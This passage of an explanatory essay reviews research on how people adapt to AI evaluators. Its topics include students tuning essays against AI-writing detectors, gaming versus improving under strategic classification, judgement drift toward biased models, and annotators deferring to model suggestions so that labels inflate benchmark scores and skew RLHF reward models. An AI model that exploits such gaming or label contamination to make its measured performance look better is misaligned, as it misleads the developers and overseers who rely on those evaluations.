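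Unlike most people facing an evaluator, these students can test their work easily and privately. A 21-year-old in To Vima's *Students Are Humanizing Their Writing by Putting It Through AI* never uses AI to write essays but runs every one through a detector before submitting it. Students also learn from one another. Muhlbauer reports in *Reflective Practice* that students at the City University of New York share their detector scores on Reddit.

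Stories like these cannot show whether student writing has changed generally or only among a few worried students. The worry is common. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,373 UK students, commissioned by the student support company Studiosity. Just over half named being wrongly accused of cheating as a cause of stress. But the reported results concern stress, and students can be anxious about detectors without changing how they write.

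The risk depends on the detector. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher describes running 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's launch through the detector Pangram, which rated all of them human. Even with that result, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Turnitin, which also makes a detector, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that it tests to keep false positives under 1% and does not report scores below 20%. The essay with "devoid" would have fallen below that 20% cutoff. Still, a student who submits 30 honest essays to a detector with a 1% error rate has a 26% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent.

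In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot's help. Tabach warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. Both groups copied heavily from the chatbot, with a median overlap of 0.953 for warned writers and 0.978 for the others, where 1 means an exact copy. Their texts were also similar in sentence length, contractions and the other features Tabach measured. But the warned writers spent longer on each piece, an average of 693 seconds compared with 571.

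Tabach then showed pairs of texts, one from each group, to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach's statistical test treats these comparisons as independent, but they involve only 41 texts, so the result is less certain than it appears. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and excluding that person's texts lowers the figure to about 52%.

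This experiment is weak evidence about the students in the news stories. Its writers faced no penalty and had no detector to practise on, and nearly all of them used AI text. A student who writes unaided and fears a disciplinary hearing has more reason to change their prose, and can check the detector's score as they revise.

That practice may not help if the school uses a different detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, before and after professional editors corrected them. The editors kept the author's meaning, and company policy barred them from using AI to rewrite text. Editing lowered the share of documents flagged as AI-written by 10.7 percentage points on one detector, MAGE, but raised it by 5.8 points on another, LastDE+. Heavier editing generally moved each detector's scores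 further in the same direction, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

The detectors also disagreed about the unedited documents, with false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100% for those written before ChatGPT. Park and colleagues used the same cut-off for every detector, and adjusting it for each one could have produced less extreme rates. They did not test commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. The editors were trying to improve the English, not to avoid detection. Even so, the results suggest that a student who learns to get a better score on one detector may get a worse score on another, and that clearer English worsens the score on some detectors.

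A school that wants students to write their own essays could ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Muhlbauer describes students advising one another to document their writing process and prepare to explain their work aloud. Asking for this evidence encourages students to do the writing themselves if that is the easiest way to produce a convincing record and explain the essay afterwards, even though a record of drafts does not itself make an essay original. This would change if software could produce believable drafts and prepare students for the questions.

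### Paying for originality

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether a reward can change how people use AI when they write. They asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a sales pitch for a digital camera. In each study, half the participants could use an AI assistant. Half of those with the assistant and half of those without it could earn a bonus for originality, and the rest could earn one for technical quality, such as good organisation or clear information.

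The researchers measured how similar the texts were by using seven programs that each turn a text into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. AI use made the texts more alike in 19 of 28 tests across the two studies. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches less alike on six of the seven measures. The stories were also less alike on most measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. On most measures, people with AI still produced more similar texts than people writing alone.

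People paid for originality still used the assistant, but they copied less from it. In the median pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% when the bonus was for technical quality. In the story study, people paid for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a matching gain in variety, so some of that extra effort may have been wasted. Much of the variety seems to have come from people's own editing.

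The bonus for originality modestly lowered technical quality. When Jo and Raghavan compared pitches with the same quality score, those written for the bonus were still more varied, which suggests that bad writing was not the only reason they differed. The quality scores came from a language model, which may mark down an unusual structure that a human reader would enjoy.

Only the most original texts earned the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard earned the quality bonus, so competition could explain some of the difference in results. The study also varied the reward, not the evaluator, so it cannot show how people would respond to an AI that scored originality.

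Still, participants were told what the reward was for but didn't see a formula, and they moved toward that goal. If they had known which program would measure similarity, they could have looked for odd words that made a text score as original. The students testing their essays on detectors have that kind of opportunity.

### When adapting is learning

Kleinberg and Raghavan argue against designing rules only to resist manipulation, because an evaluator that nobody could influence would be impossible to game but would also give nobody a reason to improve. The case for letting people adapt is stronger when they face the same evaluator repeatedly, because a writer who learns to argue well can use that skill in the next report, while padding has to be redone each time.

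*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) expresses this advantage as a formula. Let c⁺ be the cost of a unit of improvement and c⁻ the cost of a unit of gaming. Two numbers between 0 and 1, β and γ, describe how much people care about the future and how much of an improvement they retain. No rule can make people improve if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻.

When people are evaluated only once, no rule can encourage them to improve if improving takes more effort than gaming. With repeated evaluations, if β and γ are both 0.9, improving can take up to about 5.3 times as much effort as gaming before it becomes impossible to encourage. The evaluator still needs a suitable rule, and people who expect only one evaluation don't have this reason to invest in a skill.

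The pass mark also affects who improves. Suppose the report writers face the new weights, a pass is worth 2 to them, and each point of argument takes effort equivalent to 0.1. It is then worth adding at most 20 points of argument, which raises the score by 12. Writers with honest scores between 48 and 60 have a reason to improve, but those below 48 give up and those above 60 have already passed. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for setting targets that people can reach, to produce the most improvement. The company could, for example, offer a smaller reward at 45 to give weaker writers a target they can reach.

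The professional Go players provide the best evidence that people can learn from a model's evaluations, since their play improved in matches, where they had no program to consult. But a Go player can hardly raise a strong program's estimate of their position without playing better, whereas a writer can raise a model's score by padding the text.

A trial of automated writing feedback could test for the same kind of learning. Researchers would give randomly chosen students feedback for a term, then ask everyone to write a new essay without it. Teachers would mark the essays without knowing who had received the feedback.

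## Does a person's own judgement move toward the model's?

Professional Go players improved by studying programs that play far better than any human. Someone who spends as long with a flawed model might pick up its flaws in the same way. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to distinguish judgement drift from compliance and from ordinary learning, which can look identical to it.

### Compliance, learning and drift

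Suppose the report writer also reviews colleagues' reports, sees the model's score beside each one, and gives a short report a low mark. This may be compliance, meaning the writer is going along with the score and would give a higher mark without it. Or the writer may have learned from earlier scores to spot gaps in an argument, and correctly found one in this report. But if the report is good and seems thin to the writer only because the model scores short reports low, their judgement has drifted.

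Hiding the score rules out compliance, but it can't separate learning from drift, because both move the writer's marks toward the model's. To tell them apart, the test also has to include reports that the model scores wrongly. A writer whose standards have drifted will repeat the model's mistakes on these reports, while one who has learned only true things from the model won't.

Standards can also change for reasons unrelated to a model, so the test needs a comparison group that never used one. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), a study of AI-generated research ideas, had to correct for such a shift in human standards, which it measured by how much a control idea's rating changed between two rounds.

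Some experiments on AI influence don't test people again after removing the AI's advice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people chose character traits for strangers shown in photographs, first alone and then with AI advice. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted stereotypes reversed their original bias. Both changes appeared while the advice was on the screen, so people might have returned to their old choices once it disappeared.

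### How a small bias grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

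The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. The bias grew because the answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, so their answers were hard to predict from the faces. When a network can't predict an answer from the faces, it can still gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on completely random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. A network trained on almost entirely correct labels with the same slight bias kept the bias at 3 percentage points.

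Fifty new people then judged 150 sets alone and another 300 with the biased network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 33% of the time when the network's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

Those changes are compliance. To see whether people had also picked up the bias, the researchers looked at the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer to the same set. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% when people worked alone to an average of 56.3% with the AI. It was 50.7% in the first 50 sets with the AI and 61.4% in the last 50.

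Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or saw the network's answers with a false label:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

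Participants changed their answers far more often when they believed they were seeing an AI's answers, but the bias they picked up depended more on whether those answers really came from an AI. People who saw human answers labelled as an AI's changed their own answers almost as often as people who saw the real AI's answers, but their bias grew less than half as much. The human answers were noisy and only slightly biased, so there was little bias to learn from them. How often someone defers to a model is therefore a poor measure of how much their own judgement is changing.

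This experiment comes close to showing drift, but participants knew that the AI's answer would appear a moment later, and some may have been trying to match it. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be rational for someone who believes it is better at the task, so participants who picked up its bias were not necessarily being foolish.

### Accurate models and unnoticed influence

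An accurate model can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, another overestimated by 25 points on average, and the third made random errors of about the same size. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

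With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, about 8% of the algorithm's own bias. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies in which 50 people used a single algorithm for five rounds. The biased algorithm produced a bias of 5.0 points, and the accurate one reduced people's error by 3.6 points. The random errors had no reliable effect on people's bias or error.

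The participants rated the accurate algorithm as having influenced them more than the biased one, although the two algorithms' actual effects were about equal on a common scale. They didn't reliably rate the biased algorithm as more influential than the one with random errors. So asking people whether a model has changed their judgement is unlikely to reveal drift.

Only one of Glickman and Sharot's main experiments tested people after they stopped seeing the AI's output. In it, 100 people chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. Half then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. When this group repeated the task without the pictures, the share of White men among its choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the comparison group, which looked at abstract patterns,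 the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

This change lasted at least briefly after people stopped seeing the AI's output. But the question has no definite right answer, although the researchers argue from employment statistics that White men are not the correct default. The comparison group saw no faces, so ordinary photographs with the same proportions might have had the same effect. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

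### Repeating a model's mistakes without the model

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports a better test of drift, in which people first worked with an AI, then without it on cases of the kind it had got wrong. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample showed the disease if it had more dark cells than light ones in one version of the task, or more light cells than dark ones in the other. Everyone had to pass a practice test before starting.

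The simulated AI labelled most samples correctly. But in the version where dark cells indicated disease, it labelled every sample with 40% dark cells as diseased, although people could see for themselves that these samples were healthy. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people with the AI misdiagnosed an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for people without it.

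That result could be compliance, so the next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, added a phase without the AI. The figures below are error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong:

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 35% | 37% |
| After the researchers removed the AI | 18% | 33% |
| Comparison group working without AI | 5–6% | 7% |

People kept making the AI's mistake after its suggestions stopped. Measured as errors above the comparison group's, the AI's effect then fell from about 29 points to 13 in the second experiment, but only from 30 to 26 in the third.

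People also differed widely in how often they made these errors. After the AI was removed in the second experiment, the average error rate was 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Many people probably made no such errors, while others made them on most of the samples.

Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not reliably protect people from its influence. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used it said they had noticed errors, and in the third, 81% of participants did. Working alone first didn't protect them either. The comparison group in the third experiment worked through 40 samples before switching to the AI, and its error rate on the critical samples then rose from 7% to 37%.

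Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the AI may have been slow to resume examining the samples carefully, or they may have learned a new rule from its recommendations. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that the AI's error is equivalent to using a lower threshold. Under the correct rule, a sample is diseased if more than 50% of its cells are dark. The AI labelled samples with 30% dark cells healthy and samples with 40% diseased, so a threshold of 35% would fit all its recommendations.

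A person who had learned the lower threshold would also call an evenly split sample diseased. Vicente and Matute included such samples in the phase without AI, although the instructions gave no answer for them and the AI had never labelled one. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put 58% of these samples in the category its error favoured, compared with 43% for the comparison group. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. Carelessness alone would not push people toward one answer. If people had been gradually returning to careful work, their errors should also have fallen during the phase without AI, but the third experiment showed no reliable fall between the first and second halves of that phase. A learned rule therefore seems the better explanation for at least part of the effect.

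These results meet both conditions for drift, but only over a short time and for very new standards. The phase without AI came straight after the phase with it. Participants had learned what the disease looked like only minutes earlier. Some may have concluded from the AI's labels that they had misunderstood the instructions. A doctor who has diagnosed a real disease for years should be harder to sway.

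Vicente and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 86 medical students, who had more training but still judged samples by their dark and light cells. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* uses this study to argue that a single number cannot describe how a period of working with an AI affects someone. It separates how accurate students later were on the kinds of case the AI had got right from how often they repeated its error, because an average over all cases could show a gain and hide the repeated error.

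### Do warnings help?

If people learn a false rule because they trust the AI too much, a warning might prevent it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three more experiments with the same task. In the first, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

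| Group | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (175 people)** | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| **Second experiment (198 people)** | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Third experiment (243 people)** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
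| Warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The errors counted here are again those on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. After the AI was removed, people who had read that 20% of its advice was wrong had an error rate 12 points lower than people given no information. The general warning lowered the error rate by 14 points in the second experiment and 9 in the third. These are small to moderate effects, of about 0.45, 0.44 and 0.30 standard deviations.

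The statistical evidence that warnings help is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ reliably once the AI was off. In the second, the warning reduced errors over the whole task and accounted for about 4% of the variation. In the third, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly after the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped, because only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI. But the warned group's error rate was also more than twice that of people who had never used it, and a larger sample might have made that difference significant too. The best evidence for warnings is that the results favoured them in all three experiments.

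In the third experiment, warned people followed the AI's bad advice almost as often as unwarned people while it was present, but they seemed to make fewer of its mistakes afterwards. If that difference is real, the warning may have kept people from learning from the advice even when they followed it. The results with the mislabelled faces also showed that following biased advice and learning its bias don't always go together.

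Warnings did not reliably stop people from applying the AI's bias to evenly split samples. In the first experiment, people told that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong gave the biased answer for 45% of these samples, compared with 54% for people given no information. In the second, the figures were 59% with a warning and 66% without, and the differences in both experiments could be due to chance.

A general warning also doesn't tell people where the model goes wrong, which is what they most need to know. The students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either informed group, but still followed its bad advice most often. None of the experiments tested a warning that named the type of sample to check.

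### A nurse who could predict the model

Experienced professionals can also absorb a model's patterns at work. Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a case in *NEJM AI* involving a model that predicts the severity of hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an account by SickKids, the children's hospital where this happened, centres on Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who ran the clinic and oversaw the model. The model was in a silent trial, meaning that researchers observed its predictions but did not use them to guide care.

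Rickard found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers call such a change "induced belief revision". It can come from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs, or from collecting and labelling the data. Annotators who see a model's suggestions while they label data are exposed in both ways.

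The hospital attributes the change to the model and says that Rickard made no other changes to her practice. But one person's referrals can also change over three years because of experience or a different mix of patients, and the account includes no comparison clinic. It also doesn't include how many of the children who avoided a scan turned out to need one. If very few did, Rickard probably learned to judge better which children need scans. If the model consistently missed certain cases and she now misses them too, the fall in scans would be partly drift. SickKids regards the result as beneficial but warns that the same process could affect care in less positive ways.

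The case also raises a problem for trials of medical AI. If clinicians change their decisions after seeing the output of a model that isn't supposed to influence them, a later comparison of care with and without the model will underestimate its effect, because the model will already have changed the care given without it.

### Could a score have the same effect?

The experiments on faces, dots and tissue samples gave participants AI advice rather than AI scores for their work, and there seems to be no published experiment that tests whether people's judgement drifts under AI scoring. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), a philosophical account of how scores affect people, offers a hypothesis. People whose values are subtle or still developing may enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, often as a number. Value capture occurs when they adopt this version unchanged and it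 comes to dominate their decisions.

One of Nguyen's examples is a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Another comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law school rankings. Administrators changed their schools to rise in the rankings because schools that fell lost donations and applicants. They could do this without changing their minds about what made a law school good. But many applicants seemed to assume that the best school was the highest-ranked one.

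Nguyen does not count every use of a measure as capture. Someone can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel healthier, and drop the target if they don't. Capture can also be voluntary, since many people buy a tracker for the motivation. Nguyen objects that institutions design measures to be easy to count and compare, so a person who adopts one unchanged gives up the chance to fit their values to their own life.

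Nguyen's "application capture" comes closest to judgement drift. An academic may still claim to care about truth and understanding, but judge each of their papers by its citations. Similarly, the report writer might sincerely say that a good report is clear and well argued, but judge a particular report by its length. A survey about values would miss this, so researchers would have to ask the writer to mark actual reports.

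Value capture can occur without judgement drift, since a writer can put the score first and still know that padding makes a report worse. Nguyen relies mainly on examples and studies of institutions. These show that scores can change what people pursue, but they do not test people's judgement once the score is removed.

Researchers could test whether scoring shifts writers' own judgement by randomly assigning them to an evaluator that rewards length or to one that ignores it. After some weeks, both groups would mark strangers' reports, including good short ones and poor padded ones, without any model. The researchers would pay them to match independent experts' marks, which would remove any reason to please the evaluator. If the group rewarded for length gave the padded reports higher marks than the other group did, the scoring would have changed their standards.

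An opaque evaluator might change people's goals more easily than their standards. Unlike a step count, an essay score doesn't show what raises it. A writer can still aim for a higher score, but can't apply the evaluator's rule to a colleague's work without knowing it. Showing writers the rule would help them adapt, and might also make them more likely to adopt the evaluator's standards. The experiment with faces suggests that hiding the rule would only partly protect their judgement, because people picked up the network's bias from its answers alone. But they saw 300 answers in one sitting, while someone who submits a report every week would need almost six years to receive as many scores.

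## What happens when the people who label data adapt to the model?

Annotators, the people who label data, can see hundreds of a model's answers in a day, while a writer who submits one report a week sees only one score in that week. Annotators mark what a text is about, whether a claim is true, or which of two AI answers is better. Developers train models on these labels and test models against them. If annotators move toward a model's answers, developers train the next model on labels that the last one influenced, and tests based on those labels count some of the model's mistakes as correct.

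In most research on annotators, the model makes suggestions but does not score the annotators. They earn nothing by agreeing with it, although accepting a suggestion can be less work than thinking of an alternative.

Preference labels affect the next model through the reward model. For each pair of answers, the training program adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, and adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. If the reward model scores answer A two points above answer B and the annotator prefers A, P is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the annotator prefers B, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises B's score relative to A's. Training a language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*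 that RLHF assumes annotators have a preference and that the task captures it.

### Labelling with a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how GPT-4's suggestions affect the labels people choose, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, annotators labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. They had 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions. The other three groups saw them as a list of tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form.

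Annotators who had the suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for those without, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. They also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. Their results on simple check questions did not change.

A majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed when they worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, whether or not they knew that these came from an AI. All five annotators chose 8% of the proposed labels when they worked alone and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Five people who have seen the same suggestion are not giving five independent opinions, yet researchers often treat such agreement as a sign that labels are reliable. With suggestions, the number of excerpts labelled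 as being about basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19, which could change a health department's view of what persuades people.

Schroeder and colleagues then compared the same model answers with both sets of labels. They used the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The average for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase for any label was in GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support", which rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

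Some of the increase may be justified, because annotators miss things that a model finds. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a labelling project, people gave their answers before seeing the model's. The model identified that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which annotators had overlooked. The unassisted labels in the New York task were also an imperfect standard, since agreement between annotators was only low to moderate. But Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to distinguish corrections from new mistakes. Agreement was higher between GPT-4 and Llama than between either model and unassisted people, so the models may have used some labels in a different sense from the annotators.

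### How suggestions inflate a score

Suppose a model sorts 100 comments into abusive and acceptable, and annotators working alone would agree with it on 70. If they see its answers first and give way on 40% of the other 30, they accept 12 more. Measured agreement is then 82%, although the model is no better. If a is the agreement without suggestions and g is the share of disagreements on which people give way,

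measured agreement = a + g(1 − a).

By this formula, the majority in the New York task accepted about 68% to 78% of the suggestions it would otherwise have rejected.

The inflation also makes improvements look smaller. A new version that really agreed with people on 80 comments would score 88%, so a 10-point improvement would look like 6 points.

When annotators change their labels to match a model, that model can outscore a better one. Suppose a rival model would agree with unassisted annotators on 75 comments, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Of the 12 labels that annotators changed, the rival would have matched about nine before the change but matches only three afterwards. Its score drops to 69%, so the better model appears 13 points worse than the first.

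Taking a majority vote can increase the effect. If each of five annotators working alone has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong label, a majority will accept it about 16% of the time. If the label is shown to them as a suggestion, and they accept it in 40% of the cases where they would have rejected it, each person's chance rises to 58% and the majority's to about 65%. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but the suggestion gives everyone a reason to make the same one.

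### Who corrects the model?

The New York labels were matters of interpretation, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers: finding a company's greenhouse gas emissions in a table. Each of 2,784 annotators saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI but was written by the researchers, and said whether the figure was correct. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the annotator's group. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

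About 1,230 participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more let more errors pass and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. People aged 35 and over let fewer errors through, as did people who spent longer on the task. These are correlations, so scepticism may not be the cause, and sceptical people may simply be more careful.

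Seeing three wrong figures in a row did not make people noticeably more watchful, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked.

Half the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors pass, which Beck and colleagues attribute to the extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Having to find the right value may have discouraged some corrections and prevented some careless ones.

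The type of error mattered much more. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for what counts. If a model made 100 errors of each type, 18, 23 and 69 would remain after such a review, and the third type would rise from a third of the total to 63%. Errors of that type are also more likely to follow a pattern than typing errors, which makes them easier for the next model to learn.

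All the annotators saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did include an unassisted group. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, some with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, raters who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong.

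Showing raters only the search results and quotations worked better. When the fact-checker was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Raters could apparently use what the model had found without adopting its conclusion. Once they had more practice, however, the evidence no longer helped, and adding the verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall on these sentences.

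### Training people to fit a preference model

Developers can also deliberately change how annotators choose. A program that learns from preferences has only people's choices as data, so it relies on an assumed rule, called a preference model, that connects those choices to what people value. If the rule is wrong, the program can infer the wrong values. Researchers can look for a more realistic rule, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow the assumed one.

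Participants compared short routes for a delivery van in a grid game. In the simplest form of the game, each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. Route A takes it three moves farther from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1. Route B takes it three moves closer and collects none, scoring −3.

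- **Partial return** counts only the points scored along the route, so it favours A.
- **Regret** counts how far the route reduces the best final score still possible. The best score from the start is 45. After B it is still 45 (−3 − 2 + 50), but after A it is 41 if there are no more coins (−1 − 8 + 50), so regret favours B.

An annotator might choose B because it is the better route to the destination. A program that assumes annotators choose by partial return would assign more reward to B's three moves themselves, and might learn that coins are bad.

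The researchers tried to influence people in three ways. They displayed each route's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate one of these and choose by it, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage choices based on regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first without and then with the influence.

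| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choosing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, and the two small decreases were not. But the tests treat each choice as separate evidence, although each person made about 50, so the results from groups of nine or ten people are less certain than they appear. Rewording also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random jumps, where a question written to encourage a third rule moved people significantly toward regret instead.

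Showing people the numbers is only a demonstration, because a developer who could calculate them would already know what people value. Training and rewording don't have this problem. The training is closer to evaluation than suggestions are, because people were told whether each practice choice was right. However, a fixed formula judged their choices, rather than a learned model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that influencing people in this way makes the learned reward more accurate. They say they are trying to change only how people express their values as choices, not the values themselves. The game makes this testable because every participant knew the points system and the program had to work it out from their choices. The researchers then used the learned rewards to steer a simulated van. Labels from people they had influenced generally led to near-perfect driving more often.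 The researchers add that a developer may want people to follow a rule that needs less data or computing, even if people don't naturally choose that way.

Two of their results complicate this argument. Labels from people trained to use partial return produced poor rewards, partly because the data lacked certain informative comparisons. And people trained to use regret in one game and tested in another gave labels that led to better rewards, even though their choices matched regret no better than the control group's, so a closer fit to the rule cannot explain all of the improvement.

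The main objection to the method is that it trains people to fit the model's assumptions, when the model should be changed to fit people. After the training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Untrained people's choices also matched regret better. So participants trained in partial return often gave answers they did not fully agree with, because the program assumed that rule.

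Outside a game, it is also harder to distinguish changing people's values from changing how they express them. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice has no points system to consult. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form such preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a new question may create a new preference. They also note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. If a developer trained all annotators to use the first meaning, their labels would be more consistent and a reward model would predict them better. But the developer would have decided what helpfulness means, and the better predictions would not show that the model had come closer to what other people want.

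Training labelers to follow a rule is easier to defend when they endorse the rule, as most did with regret, and when people without the training also judge the result. So far this matters less for chatbots than for AI systems that carry out long tasks, because most language-model training compares single answers, where the rules largely agree.

### How adapted labels affect the next model

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop in which a model's biased answers shape people's decisions, and those decisions enter the next model's training data. The bias can grow with each generation, depending on how strongly people defer to the model and how much training exaggerates the bias.

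Suppose annotators working alone would label 20% of comments abusive, and a model labels 40% abusive. If the annotators defer to the model on 40% of disagreements, they will label 28% abusive. A new model that reproduces these labels will be 8 points above the annotators' own rate, down from 20. After another round the gap will be about 3 points, so the bias fades.

The bias grows only if training exaggerates it by more than people's resistance reduces it. If training multiplies the excess by k, each round multiplies it by g × k. The network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15, so k was 5. If people gave way on 40% of disagreements (g = 0.4), the bias would double each round until it approached its limit. If they gave way on 70%, roughly as the majority did in the New York task, any k above about 1.4 would make the bias grow.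 Noisy labels caused the exaggeration in the experiment with faces, so growth is most likely on difficult or ambiguous tasks, where labels are noisy and people have more reason to defer. These calculations assume that people's own standards don't change, and lasting bias in the annotators would make the problem worse.

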